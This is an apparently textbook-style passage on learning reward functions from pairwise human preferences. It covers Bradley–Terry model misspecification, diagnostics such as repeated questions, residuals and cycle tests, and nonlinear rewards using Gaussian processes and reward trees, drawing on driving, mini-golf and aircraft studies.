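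There is some evidence that people's driving preferences are similar. In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh asked ten people 150 questions each about driving and again found very similar weights, which they attributed to the task mainly capturing natural driving behaviour. The exceptions were one person who preferred collisions to leaving the road and another who regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. When the same ten people answered questions about a robot tossing a ball towards two baskets, their preferences fell into four groups, depending partly on which basket they favoured. The fitting procedure can therefore find differences between people, at least when the features capture them.

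Another driving study fitted two sets of weights to each participant to allow for a reward that changes, and the two sets came out very close to each other. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) offers a similar explanation for this result, which is that legal driving corresponds to only a small part of the space of possible rewards. Because both sets of weights come from the same person, their closeness is weaker evidence that different people agree.

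The features could also hide real differences. At a given distance, Katz and colleagues' collision feature has the same value whether the blue car is ahead of the red one or behind it. Suppose one person hates following closely but doesn't mind pulling in just ahead of the red car, while another has the opposite preference. Half of the questions offer a choice between following closely and hanging back, and the other half between pulling in just ahead and leaving more room. The two trajectories in each question differ only in how much room they leave, and the one with more room is always better by one unit of the collision feature.

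If each person has a weight of 2 on the kind of closeness they dislike and 0 on the other, each picks the roomier trajectory with probability 0.88 in half of the questions and 0.50 in the other half, or 69% of the time overall. The fit gives both people a collision weight of 0.80, since σ(0.80) is about 0.69, so they end up with identical rewards even though their preferences are opposite.

Questions can also hide differences. Katz and colleagues show a question, generated by maximising information gain, in which one trajectory repeatedly hits the red car and the other leaves the road and starts to reverse. Answers to questions like this show how people rank two kinds of disaster, but reveal very little about the driving style they want.

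Similar weights can't settle which explanation is right. A better test is to ask everyone the same questions and compare their answers before fitting any weights. If two people consistently answer differently but get nearly the same weights, the model fails to capture a difference between them. If their answers agree, the test gives no evidence of such a failure. Katz and colleagues gave all 15 of their participants the same 75 test questions, and a learned feature helped most with the people whose answers the hand-coded features predicted poorly. The original model seems to have been too restrictive, at least for those people. They could still broadly agree with everyone else about crashes and staying on the road, and the 2017 finding probably reflects both shared preferences and a restrictive model.

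### Estimating how much of the error is noise

The simplest diagnostic is to plot test accuracy against the number of answers. If accuracy levels off well below 100%, more answers of the same kind won't help much. But people are inconsistent, and even a perfect model of someone who wavers on every fifth question would stay below 100%, so the researcher also needs to know the highest accuracy possible.

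Asking the same question twice gives an estimate. If a person picks A with probability p, two independent answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

and the best possible accuracy on that question is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If p is 0.9, for example, the answers agree 82% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. With many different questions, the average agreement gives only a range for the ceiling. If the average agreement is a, the ceiling lies between a and

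(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

so an agreement of 75% puts the ceiling between 75% and about 85%. The repeats should be far apart, with the two clips on opposite sides of the screen the second time. Otherwise people may remember their earlier answer, or keep choosing the left-hand clip, and seem more consistent than they are.

In the speed-and-smoothness example, the person gives the same answer every time, so the highest possible accuracy is 100%. The speed-only model reaches 62.5%, and the entire shortfall of 37.5 percentage points is due to the model. If the person's repeated answers had agreed only 55% of the time, 62.5% would have been close to the best accuracy any model could achieve.

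### Finding where the model fails

The next step is to look at which answers the model gets wrong. The *residual* for each comparison is the person's choice, coded as 1 for A and 0 for B, minus the predicted probability of A. In the example, the speed-only model's residuals are −0.67 when A is faster but rougher, 0.33 in the other pairs where A is faster, and 0.50 when A differs from B only in being smoother.

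Sorting these residuals by speed reveals little, since they average exactly zero over the pairs in which A is faster. This happens because, at the best-fitting weights, the residuals multiplied by any listed feature difference always add up to zero. A researcher looking for a missing feature therefore has to sort by quantities that aren't in the model.

Sorting the comparisons by smoothness gives an average residual of −0.67 when A is rougher, 0.33 when both are equally smooth, and about 0.42 when A is smoother. This rise strongly suggests that the person cares about smoothness, but the researcher has to think of smoothness first, which is difficult. Watching the clips with the largest residuals may suggest what they have in common. If the researcher tries dozens of quantities, one will probably look promising by chance, so the researcher needs to check it against new answers.

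Residuals can also reveal failures that don't show up in accuracy. In the example of the two drivers, the model with a single collision weight predicts the roomier trajectory in every question and is right 69% of the time. A model that distinguished between ahead and behind would be no more accurate, because half of each person's answers are coin flips. But the average residual for the person who hates following closely is 0.19 in questions about following and −0.19 in questions about pulling in ahead. For the other person, the signs are reversed.

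The most convincing evidence of a missing feature is a pair of questions in which A's listed features are the same both times, and so are B's, but the person reliably picks A in one and B in the other. No function of those features, however flexible, can predict both answers. If only the differences between A's and B's features match across the two questions, a nonlinear function might still explain the answers.

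### Noise that grows because nothing fits

An algorithm can check for a bad fit while it learns. Suppose the weight vector has a fixed length and the response model includes a separate rationality coefficient, β, which is zero for someone who answers at random. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues, in their paper on misspecification, keep a joint posterior over β and the weights. The estimate of β is high if some set of weights explains the person's answers well and low if none does, because random behaviour is then the best available explanation.

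In one of their examples, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table. The robot's features do not include distance from the table, so the push looks unlikely under every possible set of weights, and β is low for all of them. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) uses a low β to decide when the robot needs a new feature. When a person corrects the robot, it estimates β. It updates its weights as usual if β is above a threshold, and otherwise asks the person to teach it a new feature. β could fall below the threshold when, for example, the person pushes a cup away from a laptop and no listed feature measures the distance between them.

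These two papers use demonstrations and physical corrections, but the idea carries over to comparisons. In the speed-and-smoothness example, the speed weight is fixed at 1. If the data include no pairs in which A is faster but rougher, the person seems perfectly consistent about speed, and the estimate of β rises without limit. When such pairs make up a quarter of the data, the estimate falls to 0.69. It falls because speed alone can't explain the answers to the more varied questions, not because the person has become less consistent.

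A careless person also produces a low β, so the repeated questions are useful here too. If someone gives the same answer to a repeated question 95% of the time but the fitted β implies that they are close to guessing, the model is wrong. Bobu and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which the wrong features explain an input reasonably well and the robot treats the remainder as slight noise. They expect this to happen more often with more expressive models, which can fit almost any single input. The only remedy they see is much more input, varied enough that eventually no single reward explains all of it. Their experiments covered only motion planning with a few features.

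### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when its assumptions fail

The tests so far don't fully distinguish bad features from a bad response model. If some set of scores, one per trajectory, matches the choices under Bradley–Terry but no weighted sum of the listed features can produce those scores, the reward model is wrong. If no set of scores matches the choices, the response model is wrong, and changing the features won't fix it.

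Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what the fit recovers in either case. Given unlimited data, fitting by maximum likelihood is equivalent to minimising

average over pairs of KL(true choice probabilities ‖ fitted choice probabilities)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. The average counts each pair in proportion to how often it appears in the data. If the model can match the true choice probabilities, the fit finds them for the pairs that people compared. If it can't, the fit is a compromise that favours the most common questions.

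The speed-only model shows how much this matters. Let q be the share of pairs in which A is faster but rougher, out of all the pairs in which A is faster. The fitted weight is

w = ln((1 − q) / q)

With q = 1/3, as in the original example, w is 0.69. With q = 1/2 it is zero, and with q = 0.6 it is −0.41. The person's preferences and answers to each question are the same in all three cases, but changing the mix of questions changes the conclusion about whether the person likes speed.

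This complicates the active methods from the previous section. Well-chosen questions help the learner reach the same weights sooner if the model is right, but they can also change which weights it reaches if the model is wrong. Katz and colleagues trained on questions that depended on each participant's earlier answers, so two people with identical preferences could have received different weights. Fitting every participant's weights to the same set of questions would remove that source of variation, but the model would still be wrong.

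### Checking whether any reward could fit

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a test that needs no features. It uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of choosing one trajectory divided by the chance of choosing the other. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over B are simply R(A) − R(B). If people compare three trajectories in all three pairings, the log-odds around the cycle must therefore cancel:

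(R(A) − R(B)) + (R(B) − R(C)) + (R(C) − R(A)) = 0

Xing shows that the converse also holds. If the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared trajectories, some set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities. In that case, a model that can't predict the choices has the wrong features or combines them in the wrong way. If the log-odds around any cycle don't add up to zero, no reward function can match the choice probabilities under Bradley–Terry.

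When choices are fairly even, the test requires about 48 answers to each of the three pairs to distinguish a cycle sum of 1 from zero with reasonable confidence. Few people would answer 144 questions about three short clips, and anyone who did would soon remember their earlier answers. Pooling answers from many people is easier, but the pooled answers can form a cycle even if each person's own answers don't.

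### When uneven attention reverses the reward

Xing's main concern is that people do not notice every difference between two options equally well. A crash is obvious in a short clip, while a slightly unsafe following distance is easy to miss. Xing models this by multiplying the true difference in reward by an attention factor that varies from one pair to another:

log-odds of A over B = default + attention × (true reward of A − true reward of B)

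The default covers habits unrelated to the reward, such as favouring whichever option comes first. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry with a different scale, and the fitted ranking is correct. Uneven attention can lead to a wrong ranking, even with unlimited data and even if people favour the better trajectory in every pair.

Xing proves this with three options, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and all three pairs are equally common. The table uses one of the effect sizes for which Xing reports a reversal.

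| Pair | True difference in reward | Attention | Log-odds | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

This could happen if B's advantage over C is obvious on screen, while A's advantages over both are subtle. To fit the scores, fix C at zero and call the other two scores a and b. When choices are not too lopsided, the Bradley–Terry fit is close to a least-squares fit to the log-odds, which minimises

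(a − b − 0.4)² + (a − 0.4)² + (b − 2.0)²

Setting the slopes to zero gives 2a − b = 0.8 and 2b − a = 1.6, so a = 1.07 and b = 1.33. The exact Bradley–Terry equations give a = 0.98 and b = 1.11. In both cases B ranks above A, although A is truly better and people choose it over B 60% of the time. B's conspicuous win over C raises its score, and A has no equally conspicuous win to keep it ahead, so a robot choosing among the three would pick B.

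The cycle test detects this. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which add up to 2.0 instead of zero.

Richer features cannot fix the ranking. The fit in this example already gives every option its own score, unrestricted by features, so even the most flexible neural network could do no better on the same data. Xing also proves more generally that choices alone cannot separate reward from attention and defaults, so many different rewards are compatible with the same answers. If people choose A over B 60% of the time, the two may be nearly equal in value, or A may be far better in a way that most people miss. A Bradley–Terry fit gives them nearly equal scores in either case.

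The cycle test doesn't detect some distortions. Suppose viewers favour familiar clips, which gives each clip a bonus that is the same in every comparison. If A is truly better by 1, the attention factor is 0.5 everywhere and B's bonus is larger by 0.8, the log-odds of A over B are 0.5 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.3. A model with flexible enough features can fit such choices perfectly, and it will rank B above A. Hand-coded features might be unable to represent familiarity, and the learned reward would then fit the choices less well but possibly be closer to what people want.

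There is still little evidence that uneven attention causes such problems in practice. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models after filtering. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations in which a Bradley–Terry model was true. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but using a single score per model lost only 0.0034 bits per vote. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result. Xing also acknowledges that the votes came from many people with many different prompts, which could produce cycles without any lapse of attention.

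Response times might help distinguish a close choice from one in which people miss a large difference. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, in 31,854 trials. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried a little, about 0.035 bits. But the large differences in that task were easy to see, so the experiment doesn't show how long people take when they overlook a large difference between two trajectories.

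A more direct check is to change how people see the clips. If slower playback, a closer view or a longer look shifts their choices, their original answers depended partly on what they noticed. Improving attention could also reduce the number of questions needed. Xing's bounds suggest that when attention is weak, the number of answers needed to tell which of two options is better scales with the inverse square of the attention factor, so doubling that factor would cut the number to about a quarter.

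## Keeping the features and replacing the weighted sum

A weighted sum of features can give the wrong reward even when the features measure everything a person cares about. It assumes that each additional unit of a feature always makes the outcome better, or always worse, by the same amount, which isn't true of many preferences.

### A favourite speed

Suppose a person wants a car to average about 20 metres per second and finds both 10 and 30 worse. A linear reward over the average speed v is w·v. If w is positive, 30 gets the highest reward, and if w is negative, 10 does. If w is zero, all three speeds tie, so no weight ranks 20 above both 10 and 30.

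The person's answers also cancel each other out. Choosing a speed of 20 over 10 is evidence for a positive weight, and choosing 20 over 30 is equally strong evidence for a negative one. If both questions are equally common, the best-fitting weight is zero, so a consistent person appears not to care about speed.

A designer who suspects this can add v² as a second feature. The reward

R = 4v − v²

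gives 3, 4 and 3 for the three speeds, so 20 is best. The designer doesn't need to know the favourite speed in advance, because the peak lies at −w₁/(2w₂) and the fit determines both weights. All the methods for fitting weights still apply.

But the designer has to know which features need a squared term, and which pairs need a product because the best value of one depends on the other. Adding every square and product raises the number of weights from 4 to 14 for four features, and from 10 to 65 for ten. Even then, the reward can have only one peak, so it can't represent the two peaks of a driver who is happy well behind a lorry or well ahead of it but hates being alongside.

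### Why linear rewards favour extremes

The same problem arises with several features. Picture each possible trajectory as a point whose coordinates are its feature values, and suppose that these points fill a rectangle or some other bounded region with flat sides and no dents. Every point x in such a region is a weighted average of the corners c₁, c₂, …, cₖ, with shares λ₁, λ₂, …, λₖ that add up to one. A linear reward therefore satisfies

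w·x = λ₁(w·c₁) + λ₂(w·c₂) + … + λₖ(w·cₖ)

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one corner is as good as any other point. An interior point can tie with the corners if all the weights are zero, but it can never be the single best choice.

If the region is convex but has a curved edge, the best point lies on the edge and can be anywhere along the curve. A linear reward can therefore produce moderate behaviour when the features constrain each other. For example, if going faster always increases danger and a danger feature equals −v², that feature has the same effect as the squared term above. Linear rewards fail most clearly when a robot can set each feature independently and the person wants a value in the middle.

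### Replacing the sum with a Gaussian process

Instead of guessing which terms to add, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, learn a function f of the designer's features, so that R = f(Φ). Their prior for f is a Gaussian process, which gives the rewards of any set of trajectories a joint normal distribution. A formula called a *kernel* sets the covariance between two of those rewards. The usual choice is

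k₀(a, b) = exp(−θ × squared distance between a and b)

where a and b are the feature lists of two trajectories. Trajectories with similar features therefore get similar rewards, and a larger θ lets the reward change more quickly. With θ = 1, the correlation between the rewards at 10 and 20 metres per second is 0.37, and between 10 and 30 it is only 0.02.

Comparisons can't determine a constant offset in the reward, so Bıyık and colleagues fix the reward at an arbitrary reference point r to zero. Their kernel is

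k(a, b) = k₀(a, b) − k₀(a, r) × k₀(b, r)

If a is the reference point r, the two terms cancel, so the reward at a has no variance and stays at zero. Bıyık and colleagues argue that fixing the reward there adds no assumption. That is true of any single reward function, but the choice of r slightly changes the prior. Before any answers, the difference in reward between 10 and 20 metres per second has a variance of 1.26 under the ordinary kernel and 0.86 if the reference point is 20. This effect should fade as answers accumulate.

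The response model is the probit:

P(A chosen) = F((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 × s))

where F is the cumulative normal curve and s is the standard deviation of the person's independent error in judging each trajectory's reward. Multiplying this probability by the Gaussian process prior gives the posterior, but the result is no longer a Gaussian process and has no simple formula.

Bıyık and colleagues therefore use the *Laplace approximation*. They first search for the rewards that maximise

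sum of log P(each answer) − ½ × fᵀK⁻¹f

where f is now the list of rewards for the compared trajectories and K is the matrix of their covariances. The second term penalises rewards that are improbable under the prior. They then replace the true posterior with a normal distribution centred on this maximum, and set its width from the curvature there. A sharp peak gives a narrow distribution. Another method, expectation propagation, is more accurate but slower.

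For the person with a favourite speed, suppose that θ and s are both 1, the reference point is 20, and the only data are one choice of 20 over 10 and one of 20 over 30. The calculation gives these rewards:

| Average speed (m/s) | Estimated reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.34 | 0.83 |
| 15 | −0.14 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0 (fixed) | 0 |
| 30 | −0.34 | 0.83 |
| 50 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

Two answers are enough to give the estimate a peak in the middle, which w·v cannot have however many answers the person gives. The standard deviations show how tentative the peak is. Far from any compared trajectory, the estimate returns to zero, so in the last row 50 metres per second looks almost as good as the person's favourite. A robot that searched beyond the compared speeds would therefore need to consider the standard deviation as well as the estimate.

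Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by maximising information gain, as they did for linear rewards. The calculation is harder with a Gaussian process, which has to be sampled at each trajectory separately, whereas one sampled weight vector gives the reward of every trajectory. They derive an approximate formula that needs only the expected rewards of the two trajectories and the variance of the difference between them. As printed, the formula seems to lack a factor of two. For two trajectories with equal expected rewards, s = 1 and a variance of 1, it gives 0.28 bits, while the response model implies about 0.17. The error probably has little effect on which questions rank highest.

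### Simulations with known rewards

Bıyık and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator, using four features, and on a simulated robot that tosses a capsule towards baskets, using two features. They generated random true rewards, some linear in the features and some quadratic, and simulated noisy answers to up to 200 questions. They ran each experiment five times.

With few features, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than the linear model when the true reward was quadratic. The linear model's accuracy varied greatly from run to run, depending on how closely a linear function could fit that run's reward. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up after some more questions.

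Bıyık and colleagues did not compare the Gaussian process with a linear reward that included squares and products of the features. That model could have represented the quadratic rewards exactly, with 14 weights in the driving simulator and 5 for the tossing robot. The simulations show that a Gaussian process beats a weighted sum of the original features, but a designer who added the right terms to the sum might have done just as well.

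The choice of test trajectories also affected the results. Random actions mostly produce dull behaviour, such as a car shuffling back and forth, so Bıyık and colleagues selected test trajectories with widely differing features. They report that if the test set contains too many trajectories, dull ones dominate it, and random questions can then seem as good as, or better than, well-chosen ones.

### The mini-golf study

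Bıyık and colleagues also ran a study in which ten people taught a real robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each participant privately gave the eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the scores or the targets' locations. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were the two features.

Each participant answered 50 questions in shuffled order. Three methods each supplied 15 of them: a Gaussian process with well-chosen questions, a linear reward with well-chosen questions, and a Gaussian process with random questions. The other five were random and served as the test. The robot then played the best shot according to each learned reward, and the participant rated it from 1 to 9.

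| Method | Test accuracy (± standard error) | Rating of final shot (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |

The first method was significantly better than each of the others on both measures (p < 0.05). But the test had only 50 answers, five per person, so accuracies of 0.74 and 0.62 correspond to 37 and 31 correct predictions. One answer changes a participant's accuracy by 20 percentage points. The test can support the claim that the Gaussian process predicted better in this task, but it is too small to estimate well how much better.

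Fifteen answers also could not have revealed anyone's full ranking. Eight targets can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and 15 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32,768 of them. Finding a good target is easier than ranking them all, which may be why the ratings separate the methods more clearly than accuracy does. The linear reward and the Gaussian process with random questions had the same accuracy, yet people rated the Gaussian process's shots 1.7 points higher on average. Bıyık and colleagues report no significance test for that difference, but it fits the corner argument, since a linear reward can predict some choices correctly and still send the ball to an extreme.

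The task was chosen so that a linear reward would fail. Speed and angle can be set independently, and several targets lie in the middle of the robot's range, where a linear reward over those two features cannot have its maximum. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the linear method sometimes did well when a participant's favourite target was near the edge. The study is good evidence that a person can teach a robot a preference for a middle value in 15 answers, but it doesn't show how often people's preferences about driving or household tasks have that shape.

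### More features and more computing

In the later journal version, Bıyık and colleagues added a simulated swimming robot with ten features. They computed these by averaging the robot's raw joint angles, velocities and torques over time, rather than designing them by hand. The Gaussian process again did better than the linear model when the true reward was quadratic. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was still behind after 200 questions, though it was improving. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of features.

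They also tested a variant for users who only want the best trajectory. Each question pairs the current best guess with another trajectory, so the person spends less time comparing bad options. In 50 runs per task, this variant reduced regret fastest at first in the driving simulator, but the original method eventually did better. For the swimming robot, the variant stayed ahead for all 200 questions. On the tossing task, the two performed about equally well.

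The variant was also much faster. With a pool of 1,000 trajectories, it chose a question in 0.12 seconds. The original method took about 83 seconds, which is longer than most people would wait between questions that take a few seconds to answer. Most of the difference comes from the number of candidates, since 1,000 trajectories form almost 500,000 pairs, but fewer than 1,000 of them include the current best guess.

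### Reward trees

A Gaussian process has no short list of weights that someone could read. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, propose a function that is nonlinear but still readable. A *reward tree* asks a series of yes-or-no questions about individual features, such as whether the speed is at least 15 metres per second. The answers divide the feature space into box-shaped regions, and each region has a single reward. For the person with a favourite speed, two questions would be enough:

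- below 15 metres per second: reward 0
- from 15 up to 25: reward 1
- 25 or above: reward 0

The tree applies these rules at every time step and adds up the results, so a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of the time it spends in each region. The reward is still linear in that sense, but the algorithm chooses the boundaries of the regions as well as their rewards.

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, fit a tree in four stages. They first use the comparisons to give each whole trajectory a Bradley–Terry score, ignoring the features. They then divide each score equally among the trajectory's time steps, and set a region's reward to the average over the steps in it. Suppose a good trajectory scores 1 per step and spends eight steps in a region, while a bad one scores −1 per step and spends two steps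 there. The region's reward is (8 × 1 − 2 × 1)/10 = 0.6.

In the third stage, the algorithm grows the tree by repeatedly adding the split that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. Finally, it prunes splits that contribute too little to justify a larger tree. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same study, reports that choosing splits by likelihood was much slower and more prone to overfitting.

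Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three simulated jet-flying tasks. Both kinds of model received the same 30 features and 1,000 simulated comparisons between 200 trajectories. The table shows the median scaled regret over ten repeats, where 0 means flying as well as with the true reward and 1 means flying at random.

| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
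| Follow another jet in a straight line | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Chase a jet that turns erratically | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Approach a runway | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The negative value means that the aircraft flew slightly better than one trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was easier to optimise. Networks were better on every task, but the gap was small except in the first. The true reward for that task was linear, which is hard for a tree to fit because it has to approximate a slope with steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees may come closer to networks as the true reward becomes more nonlinear, though they say this needs more experiments. They did not test a linear model, which would have had the right form for the first task.

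On two of the tasks, the trees matched more of the comparisons used for fitting than the networks did, yet produced worse flying. This result does not measure accuracy on new comparisons. The simulated answers contained no mistakes in the main experiment, but both kinds of model tolerated error rates of up to about 20%, and neither became much worse with only 250 comparisons.

### What a person can see in a tree

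The trees had about 20 regions, few enough to read in full. Bewley and colleagues examined their best tree for the chasing task, which had 17 regions. It correctly gave a low reward to flying below the safe altitude of 50. They could trace this reward to 30 time steps in four trajectories, and then to individual comparisons. The aircraft broke the altitude limit in only 8 of 500 flights.

The same tree had missed a preference for a middle value. The true reward was highest at a distance of 20 from the other jet, but the tree's smallest distance threshold was 43.3, so it treated all shorter distances alike. A tree can easily represent a preference like this, but Bewley and colleagues think the data may have contained too few comparisons to reveal it.

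Bewley and Lecue had already used a tree to explain why a learned reward failed outright. They collected comparisons from 62 people on four simulated tasks, about 600 per task. The learned rewards worked well for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but not for crossing a maze or driving a car to a goal. The driving tree rewarded getting close to the goal, which was sensible, but it also penalised leaving a narrow strip in front of the car's starting position and in places rewarded facing away from the goal.

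The trajectories caused the penalty. The car always started facing the same way, so it reached the goal most often when the goal lay straight ahead, and most successful drives stayed inside the strip. Sharing each score equally among all time steps then gave the strip some of the credit for reaching the goal, which made sideways position a distractor feature. A neural network could learn the same mistake from the same data, but no one could find it by reading the network's parameters. In both papers, however, the researchers who built the trees also interpreted them, and neither paper tested whether a pilot or another user could spot such errors.

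### What a better function can't add

Gaussian processes and trees can change how features combine, but neither can recover a quantity that the features don't measure. If the only feature is average speed, a Gaussian process can't distinguish a car that drives at a steady 20 metres per second from one that alternates between 10 and 30. The tree above can, because its input is the speed at every step. However, if two cars spend the same amount of time at each speed, but one changes speed gently and the other abruptly, that tree gives both the same reward unless someone adds a feature for acceleration.

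Adding many features just in case works poorly with a Gaussian process. With θ = 1, if two trajectories differ by half a unit on every feature, their rewards have a correlation of 0.61 with two features, 0.08 with ten and 0.0006 with thirty. When the correlation is that low, each answer gives almost no information about other trajectories. Lowering θ restores the correlation, but also prevents the reward from changing quickly where it should. Adding comparisons also slows the computation, because the matrix K has two rows for every comparison and the standard way of inverting it takes about eight times as long when the number of comparisons doubles.

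Trees work better with long feature lists because each split uses only one feature, but a longer list also contains more distractor features that a split might use. Bıyık and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to skip feature design and give a Gaussian process the entire trajectory. They conclude that researchers need ways to learn the features and the function f together.

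## Adding a feature learned from the same comparisons

A designer who cannot name the missing feature can add a learned feature to the reward and fit it to the person's answers. In the driving simulator, Katz and colleagues' mixed model added one learned feature to the four hand-coded ones. They trained a separate network for each of 15 drivers on comparisons that the driver had already answered.

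### The network and its inputs

In the mixed model, r = w₁·φ₁ + w₂φ₂, the network computes φ₂ at every moment of a trajectory. Its four inputs are the blue car's position across the road, its heading, its speed, and its straight-line distance from the red car. Katz and colleagues left out the blue car's position along the road, which means little by itself. Each of 100 hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on only if it is positive. The tanh function then squeezes a weighted sum of the 100 outputs into the range from −1 to 1. The hand-coded features average at most 1 in size over a trajectory, so tanh keeps the learned feature on a similar scale.

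These inputs are almost the same quantities that go into the hand-coded features. The network could not learn that a person dislikes jerky steering, for example, because its inputs describe a single moment and include no accelerations. It can, however, combine the inputs in new ways. The driver who wants speed only on a clear road needs a feature that is high only when speed and distance are both high, and a network with 100 hidden units can easily approximate that feature.

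Katz and colleagues also tried learning more than one feature per person, but kept only one because the extra features were redundant and did not significantly improve accuracy. They retained the hand-coded features to keep the reward interpretable.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a later method, related to the mixed model, in which a network learns a correction to a complete reward that the designer already has. The network receives that reward's value as an extra input, so the correction can depend on how good a state is under the existing reward. In the mixed model, the data determine more of the final reward because the weights of the hand-coded features can still change.

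### Training on one person's answers

Training treats each comparison as a prediction problem. For comparison n, let Pₙ be the probability that the current reward gives to the person choosing A, and let zₙ be 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. The usual cross-entropy loss is

loss = −(1/N) × sum of [zₙ log Pₙ + (1 − zₙ) log(1 − Pₙ)]

so each answer contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. The formula printed in the paper has sign errors: it lacks the minus sign in front and has a minus where the plus should be. Minimising the printed version would push Pₙ towards zero for every pair, whichever trajectory the person chose. Katz and colleagues could hardly have obtained their results that way, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

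Suppose the hand-coded features give trajectory A a reward 0.2 lower than trajectory B's. The model gives A a probability of σ(−0.2), or 0.45. If the person chose A, the loss for this answer is −log 0.45, or 0.80. Suppose the learned feature has a weight of 0.5 and its total over A is 1.2 higher than over B. The feature adds 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 to the difference in reward, which becomes 0.4. The probability of A rises to 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.51.

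Gradient descent finds such a feature gradually. In the example, before the learned feature makes any difference, raising its total over A by a small amount lowers the loss by 0.55 × 0.5 times that amount, where 0.55 is the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer. Gradient descent pushes the feature up equally at every moment of A and down just as strongly at every moment of B. If the person rejected B only because of a close pass in the last second, the network at first also lowers the feature for B's harmless opening seconds. Only comparisons in which similar opening seconds belong to the chosen trajectory can correct this.

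Katz and colleagues initialized the network's parameters and the weight w₂ randomly, and set w₁ to the Bayesian estimate from the querying phase. They updated the network on every pass through the data but the reward weights only on every twentieth, which they found worked better. This schedule makes sense because the starting weights already explain much of the data, and the network has to learn the rest. The weights still need some adjustment because, if the network learns part of what a hand-coded feature measures, that feature's weight should change.

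Training results depend on the random starting values, so Katz and colleagues trained 40 networks for each person, resetting the reward weights each time. They kept the five that best predicted validation answers held out from training.

### Questions made from optimised trajectories

Katz and colleagues collected all the answers before they trained any network, and chose the questions using only the hand-coded features. To make a question, they drew samples of the weights from the posterior and picked the two samples, wᵢ and wⱼ, that maximised

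p(wᵢ) × p(wⱼ) + µ × ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

The first term favours weights that fit the answers so far, the second favours weights that differ from each other, and µ sets the balance. The researchers then searched for the best trajectory under each set of weights and showed the person the two results. They started the search from ten random points because it can stop at a local optimum.

The aim was to avoid the unrealistic questions that maximising information gain can produce, such as the earlier choice between two disastrous trajectories. A trajectory optimised for plausible weights is closer to what a driver might want, so a choice between two of them should reveal more about driving style.

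The rule came from earlier work on aircraft. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, wanted to simulate air taxi landings before any air taxis were flying to provide data. An expert would compare landings under two sets of weights for jerk, acceleration and speed near the ground. The reward for landing at all stayed fixed at a high value so that the expert wouldn't spend time comparing aircraft that never landed. In simulations with known weights, the estimate came close to the true weights after about 40 questions, which would take an expert roughly 15 minutes. Reversing 10% of the answers at random made little difference, and reversing 20% slowed learning, but at 30% the estimate no longer approached the true weights.

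In those simulations, questions were also poor when µ was small, because the two sets of weights were too alike. Performance improved as µ rose and levelled off at around 500. The driving paper gives no value for µ. Its version of the rule uses posterior values that have not been rescaled to add up to one, and these shrink with every answer. If a set of weights gives each of 50 answers a probability of 0.8, its value is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.00001, and the product of two such values is about 0.0000000002. By then, unless µ is also tiny, the rule picks the two samples that are furthest apart. Both are still plausible, because they come from the posterior.

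Two very different sets of weights can also have nearly the same best trajectory. On an empty road, a driver who cares mostly about speed and one who cares mostly about avoiding collisions would both drive straight ahead at full speed. The rule measures the distance between weights, so it can't screen out a question that compares two such trajectories, whereas information gain would give that question a score close to zero.

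### The study with 15 drivers

All 15 participants had driving licences. Each answered 100 questions chosen in this way, so the questions differed between participants. Katz and colleagues used the first 70 answers for training and the other 30 for validation. Everyone then answered the same 75 test questions, which compared trajectories optimised for randomly drawn weights on the hand-coded features.

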